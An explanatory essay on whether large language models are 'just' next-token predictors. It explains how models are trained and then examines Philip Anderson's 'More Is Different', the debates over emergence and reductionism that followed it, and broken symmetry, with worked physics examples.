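# Anderson's "More Is Different" and the claim that AI is "just" next-token prediction

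## What does it mean to say that an AI is "just" predicting the next word?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which companies make by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts well which word comes next in human writing. Critics often cite this training as a reason to think little of what the models can do. Turner (2026), in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, lists "fancy autocomplete" and "just next-token prediction" among the phrases used on social media, and Piper (2026), in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, adds "word guessing program" and "spicy autocomplete". Others call a model "just matrix multiplication" or "just statistics". A Raspberry Pi blog post, *Secondary school maths showing that AI systems don't think*, uses the phrase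 "just maths".

Some people, including Turner, answer the claim that AI is "just" predicting the next word by citing Philip Anderson's 1972 physics paper "More Is Different." Anderson argued that knowing the simple laws a thing obeys is not enough to understand how many of its parts behave together, and they say the same is true of AI.

Both the dismissal and the reply depend on what a model is and how it comes about.

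### From text to prediction

Computers work on numbers, so a language model first cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that many tokens are whole words, but a token can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. A commercial model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. In *microgpt*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy builds a complete miniature language model in 200 lines of code. The model trains on 32,000 first names, and its vocabulary has 27 tokens, the letters of the alphabet plus a marker for the start or end of a name. Given "emm", it assigns a probability to each of the 27 as the next token.

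A neural network calculates the prediction from the preceding text. The name comes from a loose comparison with brain cells. Each artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the results. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. The neuron then applies a further rule to the sum. In microgpt, that rule changes any negative number to zero, so this neuron passes on 0.

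Neurons are arranged in layers, which Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, compares to the floors of a tall building. The input enters at the bottom, each floor transforms the numbers from the floor below, and the top floor holds the output. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and matrix multiplication carries out all of a layer's multiplications and sums at once. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single one, so without the bending step between them, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can.

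Current language models use a design called the transformer, which adds a step called attention. At each position in the text, the network compares the current token with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match best. The other layers work on each position separately. Karpathy's miniature has one layer and 4,192 weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion weights, and the largest models have a hundred layers or more, but the design is much the same.

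The network's last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A chatbot's answer is built this way, one token at a time.

### How training sets the weights

The weights start out as random numbers, and an untrained network produces gibberish. Training improves them against a score, the training objective. For language models the score is the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

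loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of predictions and each p is the probability of the correct token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.1 would have the same loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

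In microgpt, random guessing among 27 tokens gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among about 11 equally likely tokens. The program can then generate plausible made-up names, such as "kamon" and "vialan".

Developers still follow the loss closely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of it and proposed it as a common measure for the industry. (Perplexity is another way to write the loss, so a loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10.) The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was held back from training. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster.

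To lower the loss, the training program needs to know one thing about each weight: if it went up slightly, would the loss rise or fall, and how steeply? That quantity is the gradient. Karpathy gives a toy case. Let L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that L = 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4, and anyone who wants a smaller L should lower a. An algorithm known as backpropagation finds the gradient for every weight in a single sweep back from the loss. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the helpful direction:

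new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The program repeats this on new text a great many times. Nobody writes in rules of spelling or grammar. Researchers have to investigate afterwards which regularities the network has learned and when, and the loss is of limited help because it averages over many kinds of prediction. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and co-authors that compared small language models, at successive points in training, with simple tables of word counts. Early on, the models' predictions most resembled a table of how common each word is. Later they most resembled a table of word pairs, and then tables of three, four and five words in a row.

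### Training after the first phase

This first phase, pre-training, produces a base model, which completes documents. When Piper gave GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, the words "who was the president in 1880", it continued "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Training a model to answer questions takes a second phase, post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the two phases as sharing "almost nothing beyond the weights". That overstates the difference, because post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers replace web pages with well-written conversations and continue training the model to predict the next token.

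Reinforcement learning is the larger change. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Its predictions then provide the scores for training the language model. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly.

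*Select and Improve* (2026) sets out the two objectives as formulas. Fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a supplied response y after a prompt x. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of R(x, y), where y is now a response the model itself has produced and R is 1 if that response is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that solves a problem in 30 attempts out of 100 has an average reward of 0.3 on it, and no human-written answer appears in that calculation.

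People disagree about how much of a chatbot's ability comes from each phase of training. Piper credits post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour. Pachocki thinks the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from prediction, and Raschka holds that pre-training supplies the knowledge and post-training gives access to it. Piper's demonstration can't settle this, because GPT-2 differs from a current chatbot in size and age as well as in training. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) gives a better comparison, though an old one. The base version of GPT-4 scored 90 percent on a microeconomics exam and the version trained with human feedback scored 77 percent, but the two did about equally well across a wide range of tests. These results favour Pachocki and Raschka's view for the models of 2023. They are weaker evidence about the models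 of 2026, because developers have since put much of their effort into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Four descriptions of one model

At least four descriptions of a finished chatbot model are therefore true. All four are low-level, in that they leave out grammar, chess and anything else the model might be good at.

"Just matrix multiplication" and "just maths" describe the arithmetic that a model runs, which is multiplication, addition and a few simple functions repeated billions of times. The description fits an untrained network equally well, because training changes the numbers in the network but not the operations.

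People who say "just statistics" usually mean gradient descent, the rule that trained the model. It fits the model's numbers to a sample of data, much as a statistician fits a line to a set of points. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, wrote similarly in 2023 of "automatic computations pertaining to distributional statistics". Gradient descent also trains networks that classify photographs, so it isn't specific to language.

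The objective is a separate matter. Gradient descent improves whatever score a developer gives it, and a chatbot is trained first to predict human text and later to increase a reward. "Stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined in 2021, refers to the imitation of human text. So does Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which describes what a language model does as "modeling the distribution of word forms in text".

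The last feature is the form of the output, a probability for each possible next token. "Fancy autocomplete" and "word guessing program" refer to this feature. Very different systems can produce output in this form. Karpathy built up to microgpt from a table that counts how often one letter follows another. The table uses no neural network or gradients, but it also gives a probability for every next token and can be scored with the same loss.

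"Just next-token prediction" can refer to a model's training objective or to its output, and this ambiguity explains much of a disagreement between Piper and a reader. Piper wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not "simply next-token predictors", arguing that developers go on to train them for other things. The reader replied in a comment that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production and that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions. Both are right, Piper about the objective and the reader about the output. After reinforcement learning, a model still assigns probabilities to tokens, but these are no longer simply estimates of how a page from the internet would continue.

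### Level, reduction and emergence

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system. A physicist can describe the air in a room by the position and speed of every molecule, or by its temperature and pressure. Turner's example is the Earth, whose path round the Sun we can calculate from the position and velocity of its centre of mass, without any information about its atoms. Likewise, we can describe a language model by its weights and, perhaps, by its skills. There are also levels below the weights. Turner's favourite of the dismissals, "teaching sand to think", describes AI at the level of the silicon in the chips.

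Cognitive scientists often use a three-level scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language models. The top level is the problem a system solves, the middle level is the method it uses, and the bottom level is its physical realisation, which for a language model means weights and artificial neurons. The objective belongs at the top and the arithmetic at the bottom, but none of the four descriptions above gives the method. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Radford found that the network had learned to track whether a review was happy or angry, which helped it predict the text. Tracking mood was part of the network's method, and nobody could have worked that out from the objective alone.

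Reducing one description to another means showing how the facts in the higher-level description follow from the facts in the lower-level one. For instance, the temperature of a gas reduces to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. But people also use "reduction" for the weaker idea that a thing consists of its parts and obeys their laws, whether or not anyone can derive its higher-level behavior from those laws. Anderson's argument depends on the difference between these two meanings. *Against LLM reductionism* applies the term "reductionism" to claims that models are "just" pattern matchers, look-up tables or autocomplete engines. An argument that uses such a claim to conclude that an AI system lacks some ability, such as understanding, is a reductive dismissal.

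Emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack. A gas has a temperature, for example, though none of its molecules does. Beyond that, usage varies. Turner follows the physicist Sean Carroll in treating emergence as a relation between two theories of the same thing. The higher-level theory has its own terms and rules, which are compatible with the lower-level theory and in principle derivable from it. In writing about AI, the word more often expresses surprise. The New Atlantis uses it for abilities that no human designed or necessarily intended, such as the mood tracking in Radford's network. Other writers use it for abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. A property can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. Temperature gives physicists a new description of a gas, but it doesn't surprise them, and it doesn't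 appear abruptly at a particular number of molecules.

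## What did Philip Anderson argue in 1972?

By the 1960s, most physicists accepted that everything consists of particles that obey a small set of laws. They disagreed about what this meant for the standing of their fields. Particle physicists were searching for those laws. Solid state physicists were studying how enormous numbers of atoms behave together in metals, magnets and crystals. They had known the basic laws needed for that work since the 1920s. If the search for laws is the only fundamental research, solid state physics is closer to engineering.

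Philip Anderson (1923–2020) was a solid state physicist who rejected that conclusion. Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), in *Philip Warren Anderson*, describe a career that began in 1949 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. From 1967 to 1975 he was also a part-time professor at Cambridge, and in 1977 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on magnetism and on electrons in disordered materials. He first made his argument in a Regents' Lecture at the University of California, San Diego, in 1967, and the journal *Science* published an expanded version on 4 August 1972. (Chandra and colleagues date the lecture to 1969, but Anderson himself gave 1967, both in the article and in a later column.)

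### Intensive and extensive research

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) disagrees with a passage by the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena using known laws. Weisskopf classed high-energy physics and much of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive.

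Weisskopf counted both kinds as basic research, but Anderson had recently heard a leading materials scientist quote the passage at a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics" (condensed matter is the newer name for Anderson's field). The speaker urged the audience to accept that few or no such problems were left, only extensive science, which he seemed to equate with designing devices. By that standard, Anderson wrote, the only people doing fundamental work were some astrophysicists, some particle physicists, some logicians and other mathematicians, and few others.

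### The argument step by step

Anderson's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. All ordinary matter, living or not, obeys the same fundamental laws.
2. It doesn't follow that someone who knows those laws can start from them and rebuild the world.
3. The attempt to do so fails because of scale and complexity. Nobody can understand large, complicated collections of particles by simply extrapolating from the behaviour of a few.
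4. New properties appear at each level, and understanding them takes new laws and concepts, and as much creativity as the level below required.
5. Therefore a science isn't "just applied" physics, or just an application of whichever science lies beneath it, and research in it can be equally fundamental.

Anderson calls the first premise the reductionist hypothesis. He contrasts it with a "constructionist" hypothesis, the further claim that someone who knows the laws can work out from them how the whole system behaves. He says his opponents' main fallacy is to suppose that the reductionist hypothesis implies the constructionist one.

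In chess, for example, a person who has learned the rules can confirm that every move in a championship game was legal, but can't work out from the rules how to win one. Premise 2 is therefore a point of logic and needs no evidence from physics. It shows only that the constructionist hypothesis could be false even if the reductionist one is true.

The argument that it is actually false rests on premise 3. According to Anderson, the weak point is the inference from how a few parts behave to how very many behave together. His evidence is broken symmetry, in which a large collection of particles settles into a state with less symmetry than the laws it obeys, as atoms do when they form a crystal. He also points to superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it 30 years before they succeeded.

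The last step is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what "fundamental" means. The conclusion follows from premise 4 if fundamental research is research that needs original ideas of great generality, but not if it is research into the laws that explain all the others. Under the second definition, particle physics keeps its special status.

### The table of sciences

Anderson arranges the sciences in a rough hierarchy. The things that science X studies obey the laws of science Y:

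| Y, where the laws come from | X, where they also hold |
|---|---|
| Particle physics | Solid state (many-body) physics |
| Many-body physics | Chemistry |
| Chemistry | Molecular biology |
| Molecular biology | Cell biology |
| … | … |
| Physiology | Psychology |
| Psychology | Social sciences |

He then denies that the hierarchy makes any science X in the table "just applied Y". Psychology isn't applied biology, he writes, and biology isn't applied chemistry. His evidence is much stronger at the top of the table than at the bottom. He offers a developed theory of how the new properties arise only for many-body physics, which he regards as perhaps closer to its foundations than any other science with non-trivial complexity.

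*Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* concludes from the table that "obey" and "determine" are not synonyms. One of its examples is the amino acids in living things, which share a single handedness although the mirror-image forms are equally likely. This obstacle differs from scale and complexity because the laws allow both forms, so even the most powerful computer could not calculate from the laws alone which one life on Earth uses. The answer also depends on what happened in the past.

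### What Anderson did not claim

In "More Is Different", Anderson calls reductionism something "which I fully accept", though people often describe him as an opponent of it. Chandra and colleagues, for example, write that the article "refuted the reductionist approach to science". The two accounts conflict mostly because they use the word differently. Chandra and colleagues use "reductionism" for the idea that one can take everything apart and then reconstruct and understand it, which combines the two hypotheses that Anderson separated.

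Anderson did not propose any new forces. He warned readers not to confuse his point with the familiar fact that physicists need general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for atoms. In nearly all of his examples, the same laws apply at every scale, namely those of electrodynamics and quantum theory. Large bodies obey these laws too. In his terms, a crystal breaks the symmetry of space without really violating it.

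Anderson also valued reduction as a way of doing research. He expected the reduction of genetics to biochemistry and biophysics to have "untold consequences", and he disagreed with a recent call for scientists to stay in their own fields instead of building connections between them. He objected to people who treat such a connection as a complete account of a subject. He accused some molecular biologists of trying to reduce everything about human beings to "only" chemistry, from the common cold to the religious instinct. He argued that there are surely more levels of organisation between DNA and human behaviour than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics.

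Anderson writes of "entirely new properties" and of differences in quantity that become differences in kind. He illustrates this at the end with an anecdote in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from other people, and Ernest Hemingway answers that they have more money. The word "emergence" doesn't appear in the article, as Chandra and colleagues point out, although later writers treat the article as the founding text on emergence in physics.

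Before that ending, after speculating for about a page on how broken symmetry might continue into living things, Anderson concedes that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity arises in the simplest physical and chemical cases and the way it arises in biology and culture. The one exception, which he qualifies with a "perhaps", is that the relationship between a system and its parts is generally a one-way street. Analysis, or taking the system apart to understand it, may be possible and fruitful, but synthesis, or working up from the parts, is "all but impossible". So Anderson is confident that the higher sciences need their own concepts, but not that broken symmetry is the reason in every case.

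### How philosophers and physicists have read it

Later readers disagree mainly about premise 3. When Anderson denies that anyone can reconstruct the universe from its laws, he could mean that people can't do the derivation, or that the laws don't determine the result.

Many philosophers think he had good grounds only for the first claim, which would make the article a point about how to do research. According to *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), most of those who have tried to extract a clear philosophical position from it end up, "with some bewilderment", accusing Anderson of a simple mistake, that of confusing epistemological emergence, which concerns what people can know or derive, with ontological emergence, which concerns what exists. They have some grounds for this, because Anderson moves in a single sentence from new properties, which belong to the world, to the need for fundamental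 research, which scientists do.

Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, find no such confusion. They distinguish weak emergence, in which higher-level facts are surprising but can in principle be deduced from lower-level ones, from strong emergence, in which they cannot be deduced even in principle. They classify Anderson's view as weak emergence because he accepts reductionism and never argues that deduction is impossible in principle. They suggest that his call for a "whole new conceptual structure" may only mean a more convenient description. Their own field has many such descriptions, called effective field theories. For example, a nuclear physicist can calculate with protons and neutrons and ignore the quarks inside them, because the quarks make no separate difference at the energies involved.

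Anderson neither denies nor affirms that the behaviour of matter could in principle be deduced from fundamental laws. Accepting that matter obeys those laws does not commit him to saying that its behaviour could be deduced from them. He also uses stronger language than "inconvenient". Deriving the shape of an atomic nucleus from the fundamental laws with a computer, he writes, would take "two impossible things". Physicists would first need the solution for an infinite number of particles, and would then have to carry it over to a real nucleus, which has only a limited number.

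Mainwood (2006), in *Is More Different?*, defends Anderson's view as a metaphysical thesis, one about the world and not only about research. On this reading, Anderson holds that microscopic parts and their laws fix everything, but also that some properties of large systems differ enough from those of the parts to have equal status. The difficulty is saying how different a property must be. It isn't enough that the parts lack it, because no part of a body has the body's total mass, and total mass isn't mysterious.

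Mainwood thinks that much of the trouble comes from an ambiguity in the word "microphysical". The narrow sense covers only the properties that small systems show in isolation or as parts of some other system, while the broad sense also includes what the particles do together inside the large system. Anderson can then say without contradiction that microphysics fixes how a magnet behaves in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. This reading fits premise 3 well, where Anderson objects to extrapolating from a few particles to many. But Mainwood's clearest evidence that Anderson meant to do metaphysics comes from statements Anderson made in the late 1980s.

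Drossel (2019), in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, goes further, arguing that Anderson undermines his own reductionism. Drossel writes that Anderson says he accepts reductionism but then "gives great arguments why reductionism does not work". Drossel calls a reduction complete only if the microscopic theory contains and implies the property in question. If physicists have to add assumptions or approximations from outside the theory, the reduction is incomplete and the emergence is strong. This test for strong emergence is easier to pass than Luu and Meißner's, which requires deduction to be impossible even in principle, so the two papers can classify the same case differently while agreeing on the physics.

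Drossel's reading is the hardest to square with what Anderson wrote. Drossel takes him to admit a logical contradiction between quantum mechanics and the lopsided shapes of molecules, but Anderson says that the symmetry laws "have been, not repealed, but broken". Drossel also misquotes the central sentence, in which Anderson wrote that reduction does not imply the "ability" to start from the laws and reconstruct the universe. Drossel replaces "ability" with "possibility". Anderson's word suits a claim about what scientists can do, and that claim is enough to support his conclusion about the standing of the sciences.

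### Weinberg's reply

The best-known objection came from Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist and fellow Nobel laureate. In the 1972 article, Anderson names Weisskopf as his opponent and mentions Weinberg only in a reference to a technical paper, although *Appearing Out of Nowhere* describes the article as a response to Weinberg. The two disagreed publicly in 1987, when the US government wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator about 53 miles around, at a cost of $4.4 billion. Anderson testified against it in Congress and Weinberg in favour.

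Weinberg (1987), in *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, concedes most of Anderson's premises. He agrees that condensed matter physics is as intellectually profound as particle physics, and that it can progress without new discoveries about particles. He even supports Anderson's side with an example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise the properties that matter, such as turbulence or temperature. Weinberg cites "More Is Different" as a neat summary of why new levels need new concepts.

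Weinberg disagrees with Anderson about the conclusion. Scientists find general truths about nature and then ask why they are true, and the answer usually includes deeper general truths. For example, Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, even though Kepler's came first. Weinberg calls these links arrows of explanation. If someone starts anywhere in science and keeps asking why, like an "unpleasant child", the arrows lead down to the very small. They might have led to many separate sources, and until the twentieth century most scientists thought they did. Weinberg calls this convergence "objective reductionism", and insists that it is a fact about nature, not about how scientists organise their work. He grants that nobody could have understood phase transitions (abrupt changes such as freezing) from atomic physics without creative new ideas, but argues that real materials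 still go through them because of the particles they contain.

Weinberg's argument is weakest in its use of the word "explain". He says that quantum mechanics explains the chemistry of DNA because a large enough computer could in principle do the calculation. In 1987, physicists didn't know how to do such a calculation for a uranium nucleus, even with an unlimited computer, but he was convinced that the theory of quarks explained it "in principle". He adds that he isn't really sure what he means by that.

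Mainwood looks for a case in which the arrows of explanation don't point down. As a magnet warms towards the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, the magnetism fades as a power of the remaining temperature difference. That power, called a critical exponent, is the same in many materials made of different atoms. It depends only on the number of dimensions and on which symmetry breaks. Since changing the atoms, within limits, leaves the exponent the same, it seems odd to say that the atoms explain it. But Mainwood admits that this is a modest victory. Such quantities are rare, and the temperature at which the magnetism disappears does vary between materials. Weinberg could also ask why a material has the symmetry it has, and the answer might well involve its atoms.

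A Physics Today reviewer of *Facing Up*, a collection of Weinberg's essays, objects more broadly that the structure of science is "more web than tree", because ideas such as broken symmetry and adaptive evolution connect several sciences without depending on the details of any one. This too can be consistent with Weinberg's arrows, since an idea may apply in many fields while each instance of it still has an explanation in terms of smaller parts.

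*Less is Different* (2011) defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some other class of cases, and argues that such behaviour can still be reducible. *Emergence and Reductionism* (2017) likewise holds that neither emergence nor reductionism repudiates the other. On these terms Anderson and Weinberg can both be right about how matter works. They would still disagree about which research deserves to be called fundamental, and in 1987 funding was at stake. Weinberg himself said that how much his arrows of explanation should count in a funding decision was a matter of "taste and judgement".

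### Anderson's later versions

Anderson put his view more strongly in testimony to Congress than he had in 1972. In remarks that Mainwood quotes, he said that the laws of the higher levels don't contradict those of particle physics but are "simply independent of them" and no less fundamental. Taken literally, this would mean that the higher laws could stay the same whatever the particles did. That is roughly true of a critical exponent, but not of the temperature at which a particular magnet loses its magnetism. Two years after testifying, Anderson defined an emergent property as one that appears only in a sufficiently large and complex system, "by virtue of that size and complexity".

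In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) describes the article as an early manifesto for a movement to explain how complexity develops out of simplicity. By then he freely used "emergent" for properties that do not already exist in a system's underlying material, and he had added disorder and chaos to broken symmetry as sources of complex behaviour. He was still disputing the view, which two physicists had expressed in The New York Times, that other branches of physics only apply fundamental laws known since the 1920s. If broken symmetry and the rest are not fundamental, he asked, "what are they?" He counted neural networks among the new fields and warned against forcing these subjects into a single theory before anyone has specific, testable mechanisms to connect them.

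Anderson's 1995 statement is more careful than the testimony. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* quotes him as saying that what emerges is "not conceptually consequent" from the more primitive level, even though it obeys that level's laws. This claim about concepts would be true of the glass of water even if Weinberg's computer correctly predicted the path of every molecule, because the tape would still not contain the idea of turbulence.

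## What is broken symmetry, and why does it need many particles?

Anderson's main evidence against extrapolating from a few particles to very many is broken symmetry. A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same, such as turning a square by 90 degrees. The laws of physics have symmetries too. They are the same in every place and direction and, for ordinary matter, in a mirror. Many pieces of matter break at least one of these symmetries. The atoms of a crystal sit in particular places, a magnet points in a particular direction, and a sugar molecule twists one way and not the other.

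Freezing removes symmetry, although ice looks more symmetrical than water. Sethna (1992), in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, points out that water is the same after a rotation through any angle, whereas an ice crystal is the same only after certain rotations.

### From ammonia to crystals

Anderson begins with a puzzle from when he was a graduate student. Chemists describe ammonia as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens are slightly positive, so the molecule has an electric dipole moment, a separation of charge that points in a definite direction. But his nuclear physics professor taught that nothing has a dipole moment, and the proof relied only on the symmetry of space and time.

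The answer is that the proof covers only stationary states, which do not change with time. An ammonia pyramid does change. Its nitrogen atom passes through the triangle of hydrogens and comes out on the other side, although by the rules of classical physics it has too little energy to get through. Physicists call this tunnelling. Anderson then moves on to heavier and larger systems:

| System | Number of atoms | Anderson's account |
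|---|---|---|
| Ammonia (NH₃) | 4 | Turns inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second |
| Hydrogen phosphide (PH₃) | 4 | Does so at a tenth of that rate |
| Phosphorus trifluoride (PF₃) | 4 | Nobody has observed it to invert |
| Sugar | About 40 | Never inverts |
| A crystal with a dipole moment | More than 10²² in a cubic centimetre | Would not reverse by itself within the age of the universe |

Two formulas show why a stationary state has to share the symmetry of the laws. Call the two pyramids L and R. They are mirror images, so they have the same energy, E. Quantum mechanics also allows superpositions, states that are sums of L and R. If tunnelling connects the two with strength t, the stationary states are

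(L + R)/√2, with energy E − t

(L − R)/√2, with energy E + t

A mirror swaps L and R, which leaves the first state unchanged and reverses the overall sign of the second. No measurement can detect that sign change, so both states are symmetrical, and in each the dipole moments of L and R cancel. A molecule that starts as L is a combination of both states. Because their energies differ, their relative phase changes over time, which turns L into R and back. The frequency is the energy gap, 2t, divided by Planck's constant. For ammonia, the measured gap corresponds to about 24 billion cycles a second, close to Anderson's round figure.

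The formulas also show why the rule stops mattering in practice. If t were zero, both energies would equal E, and L would be stationary. If t is tiny, L lasts so long that nobody could tell the difference. The exact theorem allows for the case where t is zero. As *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel, 2019) states it, a symmetric system has either a single lowest-energy state, which is symmetrical, or a set of them with equal energy that the symmetry turns into one another. Anderson's claim that a stationary state "must always" have the symmetry of the laws is a little too strong, though he warned readers that he was greatly oversimplifying.

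His figure of three billion inversions a second for hydrogen phosphide, or phosphine, is further off. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, report that scientists had looked for this inversion for more than 80 years without seeing it. They calculated an energy gap nearly ten billion times smaller than ammonia's, which means the molecule would turn inside out a few times a second at most.

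The correction supports Anderson's view that lopsided states can last, but it weakens the examples as evidence that this takes many particles. Phosphine has as many atoms as ammonia. The main relevant difference is the energy barrier between the two pyramids, which McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, puts at about 1.5 electronvolts for phosphine and 0.22 for ammonia. The tunnelling rate falls roughly exponentially as a barrier gets higher or wider, so a moderate change in the barrier produces an enormous change in the rate. The examples so far show only that a high barrier can preserve a lopsided state.

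Each sugar molecule keeps its handedness, but a chemist who makes sugar from simple ingredients gets equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules, so the symmetry survives on average. Only living things produce a population with a single handedness. In 1927 the physicist Friedrich Hund noted a paradox even for a single handed molecule. Its lowest-energy state should be an equal superposition of left and right, which would not rotate polarised light, yet real samples do. McKenzie argues that tunnelling in such molecules is so slow that very weak disturbances from the surroundings destroy the superposition. The same thing happens to ammonia in a dense or warm gas. Physicists still dispute how this process leads to one definite outcome.

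The number of particles starts to matter in crystals. Many crystals have a dipole moment in every repeating unit, all pointing the same way. The opposite arrangement has exactly the same energy, and in some crystals an electric field can produce it. Without a field, a vast number of units would have to reverse together to reach it.

### A magnet in one equation

*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) derives this effect from the simplest model that shows it, a magnet. Each atom has a spin, a tiny magnet that points either up (+1) or down (−1), and two neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they point the same way. Reversing every spin at once is the model's symmetry, because it doesn't change which neighbours point the same way and so leaves the energy the same.

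Start with one spin in a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to the temperature. The probability of "up" is proportional to eʰ and the probability of "down" to e⁻ʰ, so the average value of the spin is

m = (eʰ − e⁻ʰ)/(eʰ + e⁻ʰ) = tanh h

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero when h is zero, so a single spin averages zero without a field.

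Now add the other spins. Each neighbour acts on a spin like a small magnetic field, which fluctuates as the neighbour flips. Pierre Weiss, building on work by Pierre Curie, simplified the problem by replacing the fluctuating neighbours with their average, m. This is the mean-field approximation. The field on every spin is then proportional to m, and it counts for more when the temperature T is low. With no outside field, the equation becomes

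m = tanh(m Tc/T)

where Tc is a temperature that depends on how strongly the spins interact and how many neighbours each one has.

The average, m, now appears on both sides of the equation because the spins produce the field that aligns them. We can solve it by guessing m, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. At T = 1.1 Tc, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.43, then 0.37, and eventually zero. Every other guess also ends at zero, so there is no magnetism above Tc. At T = 0.9 Tc, a guess of 0.9 gives 0.76, then 0.69, and settles near 0.53. A guess of 0.1 rises to the same value, and negative guesses settle near −0.53. Zero is still a solution, but it is unstable because even the smallest departure from it grows.

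At 0.9 Tc, then, about 76 percent of the spins point one way and 24 percent the other. The equation treats up and down identically, but each of its stable solutions has more spins pointing one way than the other.

The order parameter of the magnet is m, a number that is zero in the symmetric state and nonzero in the broken one. Its sign indicates which of the two broken states the magnet is in, and its size measures how strongly the spins are aligned. The change at Tc is a phase transition, which is continuous in this model. As the temperature rises, m falls to about 0.17 at 0.99 Tc and reaches zero at Tc, where its curve has a sharp corner. Other transitions involve a jump, such as the change in density when water boils.

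### How the number of spins enters

The equation for m doesn't contain the number of spins, N, so it predicts a sharp transition even in a small magnet, where none can exist. Kadanoff calls this a "grave failure" of the approximation. How long a magnet stays at +0.53 does depend on N.

To reach −0.53, the magnet must pass through m = 0, where its free energy is higher. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and entropy measures how many arrangements of the spins give the same m. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) gives the free energy per spin for a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other.

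 With that paper's formula, the barrier at 0.9 Tc works out at about 0.008 kT per spin, where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Call it 0.01 kT. The barrier for the whole magnet is N times as high, and the average time before a random fluctuation carries the magnet over it grows exponentially with that height:

| Number of spins | Height of the barrier | The flipping time scales as |
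|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 kT | e¹, or about 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 kT | e¹⁰, or about 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 kT | e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³ |

Suppose the magnet of 100 spins reverses about once a nanosecond. The magnet of 10,000 spins would then take around 10³⁴ seconds to reverse, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Each spin follows the same rule in both magnets. Someone who had studied only the small magnet would have seen its magnetization wander between positive and negative and average zero, and could easily have expected the same of a larger one. This is the few-to-many step that Anderson warned about.

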